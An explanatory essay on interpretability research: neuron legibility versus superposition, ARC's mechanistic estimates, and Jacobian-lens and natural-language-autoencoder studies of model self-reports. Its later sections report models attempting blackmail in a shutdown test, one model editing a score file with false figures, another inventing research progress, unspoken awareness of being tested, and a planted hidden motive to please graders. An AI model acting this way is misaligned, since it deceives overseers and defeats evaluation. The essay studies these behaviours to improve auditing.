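Researchers built sparse autoencoders because the neurons in a model's feed-forward steps seemed too tangled to study directly. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

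The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores the features along directions that are not quite perpendicular. For example, two neurons can represent three features. The neurons' outputs form a point on a plane, and each feature is an arrow 120° from the other two. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the value measured along its own arrow is 1, and the value along each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5. The network can set negative values to zero, which leaves only the active feature. If two features are active together, both with strength 1, each measures 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so both strengths are wrong. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

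A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network could represent many more features than it has neurons. Each neuron would then contribute to several features that have nothing in common except that they seldom interfere with one another, and knowing two of them would tell a researcher almost nothing about a third.

Superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe, though. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. In the simplest, a network with two neurons and two features might place the features along perpendicular directions at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

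### The case that neurons are legible

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped produce the original evidence for superposition, now thinks that he and others misread it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he returns to a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, which they took to mean that the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published example.

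He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern changes to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after the changes, with the same number of weights and the same training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition explained why the original's neurons were hard to interpret, the small versions' neurons should have mixed unrelated things together to save space.

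Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends what it detects beyond its original trigger. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each extension made sense when it happened, but the triggers might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

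For language models, his main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

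The change from 1.7% to 90% overstates how much more researchers understand, because the two projects used different models, tools and criteria. Counting poles separately may also account for some of the increase, since a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative can count as two poles with one job each. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. He added a score partly because early readers wanted a number.

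Earlier work mostly described a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what the neuron then adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John.

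Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons add only one concept, since a neuron could add different concepts in different contexts. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represented something related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

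In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and another model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

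The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a vague description can distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text. Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of passages, and its description correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 495. The 73% figure is better evidence because it depends on the neuron's effect. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

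### Objections to the neuron results

Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons are manageable partly because few matter at any one time. When they switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen subnetworks on each token, the model's error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply by an anonymous group, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep error within the same rise. Within a model family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

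| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even with a perfect label for every neuron, fully explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model picks one word could involve 286,000 labels. The group also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one subnetwork, which handles every token, fully switched on. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. The group has not directly tested Cammarata's 90% figure but plans to do so next.

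The choice of texts could also affect the results. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would still be accurate for gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. The author suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, which is demanding but sensible. Success on ordinary text is not enough if the purpose is to anticipate unexpected behaviour.

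Some evidence points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. The neurons explained the network less completely and were harder for people to understand. However, AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata claims that newer architectures are tidier. For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

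Cammarata could be right about neurons even if superposition occurs elsewhere in the same model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Most of the sparse autoencoder results concern the residual stream or the output of a layer, so the neurons could be legible even if part of the activity there remains unexplained.

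### A stricter standard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the SmartVault problem, counts a model as explained only when someone can deduce how well it performs. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

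ARC treats an explanation as a "mechanistic estimate" of a model's performance, one deduced from the model's structure and weights instead of from a sample of its answers. Some of these estimates are very poor. For example, someone who knows only that a model has to choose between ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare it with random sampling, where testers run the model on many inputs and count its mistakes. A good estimate should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists, given suitable hints about the model. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) calls this the matching sampling principle.

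The other, surprise accounting, asks how many coincidences the explanation leaves unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the facts the explanation relies on + surprise that remains once they are known

A fact that had probability p of being true adds −log₂ p bits to the total, so a 1-in-2 result adds 1 bit and a 1-in-2,048 coincidence adds 11. ARC considers a model fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select its weights. Training can account for that much luck, but an explanation that relies on more probably leaves out the reason the model works.

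ARC wants such estimates because sampling often misses rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of estimating the probability of such a failure from the learned algorithm, without having seen an example, and then training the model to reduce that probability.

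### The simplest example

ARC's smallest worked example has 10 weights. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to say which position holds the second-largest, which with only two numbers is the smaller. It keeps two hidden values as it reads. In a tidy version that ARC built by hand, these end up as

h₁ = max(x₁ − x₀, 0) and h₂ = max(x₀ − x₁, 0)

The score for position 0 is h₁ − h₂, the score for position 1 is h₂ − h₁, and the model picks the position with the higher score. This version is always right. For example, if x₀ = 3 and x₁ = 5, then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the model correctly picks position 0.

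The trained model is a slightly inaccurate copy. After rescaling its hidden values, which doesn't change its answers, ARC proved that the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is always

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. To be right, the model needs Δ to be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. The values of a₀ and a₁ depend on where the point (x₀, x₁) lies, and there are six wedge-shaped regions to check.

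In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough. For example, where both numbers are positive and x₁ is well above x₀, a₁ is larger than a₀, so a₁x₁ must exceed a₀x₀ and Δ is negative, as it should be. The other two regions lie on either side of the line x₀ = x₁, where the numbers are close and the coefficients have to be almost equal. ARC found that the coefficients match to within about 1 part in 2,048.

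Because they don't match exactly, the line where the model switches its answer is slightly tilted from the true one, and the model makes mistakes only on points between the two. The test inputs are spread evenly in every direction around zero, so the error rate is the share of the circle between the two lines, about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

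The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 10 bits for the signs of the 10 weights.
- 4 bits for whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions.
- 22 bits for the two near-matches, at 11 bits each.

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation gives the right error rate. ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the model, since training probably had to tune the coefficients to be nearly equal. ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so even for a model with 10 weights, concluding that it is fully understood takes some judgement.

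### Why the method stops working at 432 weights

The larger models that ARC discusses do the same task with longer sequences.

| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy of the trained model | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built model | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Partial |

Checking every region works for a model with 10 weights, but the number of regions grows exponentially as the computation gets deeper. A complete list of regions for a deep model could be correct and still fail as an explanation, because it would contain more surprise than the weights. For the model with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and its estimate was then roughly as efficient as sampling.

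The model with 432 weights has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out approximately what five of them compute. One computes the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and another computes how much the most recent number raised the maximum. The other three compare the most recent number with a maximum, which in two cases excludes one earlier number. ARC used the same idea to build a better model by hand, but could not match most of the trained model's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. Most of the trained model's other 11 neurons have many more strong connections than these five, and small errors in describing the simpler neurons grow as the analysis moves on to the more connected ones.

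ARC can't yet estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, so it says it has not explained the model. Matching sampling's efficiency on most of the larger models in the collection would, in its view, be a major breakthrough. The 70-billion-weight Llama model is about 160 million times the size of the 432-weight model.

ARC has made progress on untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a way to estimate the average output of a network with random weights without running it. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. Hilton compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, handling what training adds, to be much harder.

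ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimate could always do strictly better than sampling, by a particular margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The weaker conjecture, that an estimate can at least match sampling, is still open. These results concern the efficiency of estimates, not whether an inspector can find a particular mechanism. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can build a mechanism into a model that no efficient test will find.

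### Naming the parts and predicting the whole

Cammarata's 90% and ARC's 32 weights are compatible because they measure different things. A person can know what a neuron responds to without knowing what the network will do when thousands of neurons act together. In ARC's small, partly understood model, for example, five of the 16 neurons have short, fairly accurate descriptions, but these aren't enough to work out the model's accuracy.

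Small errors in the descriptions are one reason. Suppose each of 286,000 neurons contributes to the choice of a word, and each description gets its neuron's contribution wrong by a small amount, ε. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about √286,000 × ε, or 535ε. If they all have the same sign, the total is 286,000ε. In either case, errors too small to matter for one neuron could add up to change the predicted word, and nobody can tell how they combine without studying the neurons together.

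Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect list of features would not make a model's weights readable. Because features share the residual stream's limited dimensions, two of them can have a strong connection that does nothing useful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. Someone who read those connections as program code would describe mechanisms that the model never uses.

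A method can also predict a model's overall behavior without explaining what its parts do. ARC ultimately wants an algorithm that produces estimates automatically, and says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for it. Such an algorithm might correctly estimate that a model will fail on one input in a billion without showing what any neuron does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other things. A tested description of one neuron can meet those two conditions without predicting anything about the model's overall accuracy.

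Which standard to use depends on what the explanation is for. Labels may be enough to find where a model represents Texas and change it to California, but not to support a claim that the model will never do something, because that claim depends on combinations of parts that nobody has tested.

### Whether the remainder is evidence of harm

The existence of unexplained structure is almost no evidence about whether it is harmful. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds that a model contains a harmful mechanism by a factor of

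P(observation | harmful mechanism) ÷ P(observation | no harmful mechanism)

All large models have unexplained structure, whether or not they contain anything harmful. The probability of finding such structure is therefore close to 1 in both cases, so finding it neither raises nor lowers the odds that a model contains something harmful.

Even a small unexplained share of a large model is not very reassuring. The 70-billion-weight Llama model has about 2.3 million feed-forward neurons, or 4.6 million poles. If 2–4% of those poles were not understood, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, that would leave roughly 90,000 to 180,000 poles unexplained. A harmful behaviour could also come entirely from neurons with innocent labels, such as one that detects signs of a test and another that makes a refusal more likely.

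The unexplained part of a model is probably not a random sample of its contents. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders are more likely to learn features that occur often in the training text. The autoencoders are therefore more likely to miss a mechanism that operates only in rare circumstances, and some of the behaviour that people fear most would be rare. But far more of what they miss is presumably harmless knowledge, such as the names of small villages and the rules of obscure card games.

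Researchers have found safety-relevant content by looking where nobody had looked before. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of activations to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they supported these findings with other methods. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that have had further training. They also tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity information, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

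These findings show that unexamined content can matter, but not how often it does. The researchers were looking for problems, often ones that someone had deliberately built into the model. Studies that examined neurons more generally found mostly ordinary content, such as "John" and "do it yourself".

A search that finds nothing can be informative, depending on how likely it was to find the mechanism if it were there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain harmful mechanism, and uses a method that detects the mechanism 60% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability falls to (0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9), or about 4%. Researchers usually measure a method's detection rate by planting mechanisms in models and counting how many it finds. Mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be harder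 to detect. If the true detection rate were only 10%, finding nothing would lower the probability from 10% to just 9%.

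## What a model can and cannot report about its own processing

When asked how it reached an answer, a model gives an explanation that usually sounds reasonable but may be inaccurate. The explanation is another output, and the model may produce it by a process unrelated to the one it describes. If these explanations were reliably accurate, researchers would have much less need to study the model's neurons.

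### A false account of a right answer

Besides the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and includes features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that favour answers ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number that best fits both.

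When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

The model's explanation is false, but it is hard to call it a lie. A pupil who lies about how she did a sum knows how she did it and says something else. To do the same, the model would need a representation of its own two paths that could influence its reply, and nobody has found one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Getting sums right and imitating human explanations each reduced its training error, and neither required it to represent how it adds.

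This makes the addition case different from the Texas case, where the model computes a piece of information and leaves it out. The model handles last digits separately, but it may have no information about doing so.

People also give confident, wrong accounts of their own thinking. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) mentions the addition result alongside experiments on choice blindness, in which people explain choices they did not make. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache argue that human introspection is real but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thought. Something similar may be true of language models, which can report some of what they compute.

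### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's activations that the model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a given word, immediately or later in the text.

A small change to the residual stream at one layer and token position alters the final layer's vector at that position and later ones. This relationship is roughly linear for small changes, so it can be described by a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. When computed on a single prompt, the matrix combines a pattern's general tendency to make the model say a word with the pattern's effects specific to that prompt. If the question is how many legs an animal has, a change towards "spider" might mainly make "8" more likely.

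The researchers separate the two by averaging over token positions and 1,000 passages of text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all passages

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. Few passages ask about legs, so the link from "spider" to "8" should almost vanish from the average, while the link from "spider" to the word "spider" remains. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step:

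lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm function rescales the vector, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers includes "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word.

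Each token has its own direction in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these directions can reproduce practically any activation. The researchers therefore limit the J-space to vectors that can be built from a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. In every layer they measured, such combinations reproduced less than 10% of the variation in real activations beyond what random directions would reproduce. Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping, such as whether a digit begins a page range in a citation.

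### What the J-space does

To test whether the lens finds more than the words a model is about to say, Gurnee and colleagues changed what it found, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer to the legs question changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The answer changed to match the new middle step in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

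They also found a direction for each of many concepts without using the lens, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variation. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the inside part with the inside part for another sport, that sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the outside part instead, this happened in 5% of trials, and in none when they stopped the change from spreading into the J-space. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore has almost no influence on whether it names that concept.

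Another experiment used passages in Spanish. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. All three tasks require information about the language, so the model evidently gets it from somewhere other than the J-space when it continues a text.

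The same information can also move into the J-space when the model needs it to answer a question. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model must track how many characters it has used. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the lens showed no numbers, and an intervention that would have changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on where the lines broke. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. The same intervention then changed its answer to 65. So a model may be able to report something that is not currently in its J-space.

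The researchers tested what depends on the J-space as a whole by removing the ten strongest token directions at every position across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say so that it could still answer. The model could classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, find answers in a passage and do multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions that needed an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5.

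Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. The multiple-choice results fit this, but TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the fact itself, was among the tests where the model's score fell below Haiku's.

Removing the J-space hurt the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing a step down saves the model from having to hold it internally. If they are right, a model reasoning through several steps must either write them down or hold them in the J-space, and researchers can read both to some extent. The exception is a routine the model has learned well enough to need neither.

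The lens also helps describe what is missing in the addition case. On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, researchers found 21, then 42, then 49 in the J-space of Opus 4.5 as they moved up the layers. The model therefore seems to hold its intermediate results in a form it could report. But the list of words doesn't describe how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21.

### Naming an injected thought

A model's reports about itself are usually hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can get around this by adding the pattern for a concept to the model's activations, telling the model that someone may have injected a thought, and asking what it notices. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this kind of test in 2025, and according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, he found that models can sometimes report what he injected.

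Gurnee and colleagues used a variant in which they wrote the start of the model's reply, including a claim that it had detected a thought. When they had injected nothing, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it said the thought was about lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the right one in most trials. The injection did not make the model say "lightning" earlier in the reply, so it wasn't just making the word more likely throughout.

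The model's answer depended on information it carried forward from the question. About 1% of the attention heads in the relevant layers are especially good at copying J-space content from one position to another. Switching off these heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce them.

This is good evidence that an internal state can cause an accurate report. But the experiment only tests whether a model can name an injected thought, because the researchers had already written that it noticed one. The model also answered "elephant" when nobody had injected a thought. The method suits things with a name, such as lightning. It would be much harder to inject "I am adding by two parallel paths" and see whether the model mentions it.

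### Suspicion of being tested

Developers often test models in staged situations. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A model that behaves well because of this recognition might behave differently in a real situation.

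Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens while Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it had written anything. The lens returned "leverage" and the fragment "black" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the news of the shutdown, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. They then removed the directions for 28 words and fragments related to tests, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the prompt.

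After the change, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 unaltered runs and in 13 of the altered ones. If the change had no effect, the chance that all 13 attempts would fall among the altered runs would be about 1 in 8,000, or somewhat higher because the runs shared six prompts. The model still refused in the great majority of altered runs, often giving the reason that blackmail is wrong.

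So recognising the test probably contributed to the model's good behaviour without fully explaining it. The fall from 71% to 3% is harder to interpret. The researchers removed directions that, by construction, help the model produce words such as "scenario" and "testing", so the removal might make it harder for the model to express a suspicion even if it still had one. They also compared the altered model with the untouched one, not with one that had lost 28 unrelated directions, so some of the blackmail could be a side effect of removing directions at all.

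The unaltered model stated its suspicion in most runs, so this is not mainly a case of silence. The researchers have two better examples of silence. In one, an automated auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated the lens's output, but the model did not mention the search results and described some invented research progress instead. In the other, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as the model typed the false figures.

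A more controlled experiment gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs of options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. The researchers found out which option the model preferred, then started its reply with the other one. The word "BUT" became far more prominent in the J-space than when they started the reply with the preferred option, yet the model still argued for the option it hadn't preferred in 88% of cases. When they started the reply with a factual error or an opinion that plainly didn't fit the person described, the model argued for that opening only 3% of the time.

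### What a list of words leaves out

The lens can only return single tokens, and many concepts take several. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", "photosynthesis" as "phot", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A concept with no short name may not show up at all. Gurnee and colleagues partly fixed this by building a direction for each of about 12,700 common words of any length, using passages that lead up to that word. This version found "blackmail" where the original found only "black", but it sometimes returned the answer and missed the steps before it.

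A list also doesn't show how its words fit together. "Fake" could mean that the model thinks the emails are fake, plans to fake something, or expects the executive to fake something. In the case of the edited scores, the surrounding actions make the meaning fairly clear, but a monitor that flagged every occurrence of "fake" would have to distinguish these meanings. The researchers also do not know whether the lists from the early layers are noisy because the model has nothing reportable there or because the lens can't read what is there.

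Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory behind the paper's title, which holds that the brain shares a small selection of its information through a "global workspace". They regard the finding as a landmark but note that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a language model lacks while it processes a single token.

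Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, are more cautious in the same collection. They accept that some representations are available for both reasoning and report, but they are not convinced that these form one connected system. The lens selects patterns for their influence on future words, so the patterns it finds might have little else in common. They also distinguish the J-space from any true workspace a model may have, and say the two might only partly overlap.

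This disagreement matters in practice because, if there is one workspace, a good enough lens could in principle show everything a model can report. Researchers would have to find each route to speech if there are many separate ones, and a clean reading from one would provide little information about the others.

### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders avoid the single-word limit by describing an activation in ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the method, which uses three copies of the model under study:

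1. The target model, which stays fixed, processes some text, and the researchers record an activation from one of its middle-to-late layers.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance between the original activation and the reproduction.

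An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation as if it were a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text behind each activation. At that stage, the reproductions captured about 30–40% of the variation in the activations, rising to 60–80% by the end of training. The score does not require the descriptions to be readable, but the summaries gave them a readable style, and a penalty for drifting too far from that style kept them readable.

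The descriptions can reveal what a model is going to do. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model's ending then matched the edit.

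The descriptions also helped solve a practical problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. For one message that mentioned vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before it reached that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

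### How often models show unspoken awareness of tests

Anthropic used the descriptions to check whether models were aware of being tested without saying so. In tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never said it suspected a test. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

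The last figure shows that the verbalizer does not bring up tests at random. If its false-alarm rate on tests were also about 1%, nearly all the cases behind the 16% and the 26% would be real. But the rate could well be higher on tests, because they tend to look artificial. An activation might encode that some text resembles a benchmark problem without the model treating its situation as a test. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, and could infer from the resemblance that the situation is a test.

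Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare the descriptions with the truth, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Instead, they rewrote tests to look more realistic and confirmed that the signs of awareness became less frequent. This decrease would be expected whether the descriptions track the model's suspicion or how artificial the text looks.

The Jacobian lens gives some independent support. Gurnee and colleagues used it to score activations from audits of Opus 4.6 by how strongly they pointed towards "fictional" and "simulation". The autoencoder method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness, and the lens scores distinguished these from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. The two methods work differently, so most of the flagged cases are probably not artifacts of the verbalizer. But both use the same activations,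 and an activation that merely encodes artificial-looking text could cause false positives in both. Lens scores were higher than in ordinary conversations with Claude for only 10 of 16 sets of tests.

### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also tried the autoencoders in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The motive was to please the automatic graders used in training, which the model had learned to regard as having particular biases. An AI auditor had to identify this motive. With the autoencoder, it succeeded 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

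This is at least a fourfold improvement, but the auditor still failed in about six out of seven attempts, on a model with a motive deliberately planted for the auditor to find. The lens can look more impressive on a model trained in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in that model's J-space even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never in a comparison model's. But they knew which two words to count because they already knew the motive. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen those words among other top words such as "assistant" and "chat".

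### Invented details

Some claims in the verbalizer's descriptions are false. The description for the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the theme of the text. For example, if a passage mentions a dynasty, the description might name a king who is not in the passage. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

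Anyone can catch a false quotation by checking the text, but a false statement about what the model is thinking may look just as plausible, with nothing to check it against. The compute required also limits checking, since the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks where the right answer is available. (Mossing, who works at Anthropic, also helped develop the original method.) They asked the model to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written or an essayist's native language. They tried 32 wordings of the question, giving the model either the text itself or descriptions of its own activations on the text. The model did better with the descriptions for almost every wording.

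This suggests that the activations held information that the model couldn't use when asked directly. But the verbalizer's early training used notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, on what mattered in each text, so the verbalizer may have learned to draw conclusions that Qwen3-8B itself does not draw. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so some language models can report what Qwen3-8B fails to report here.

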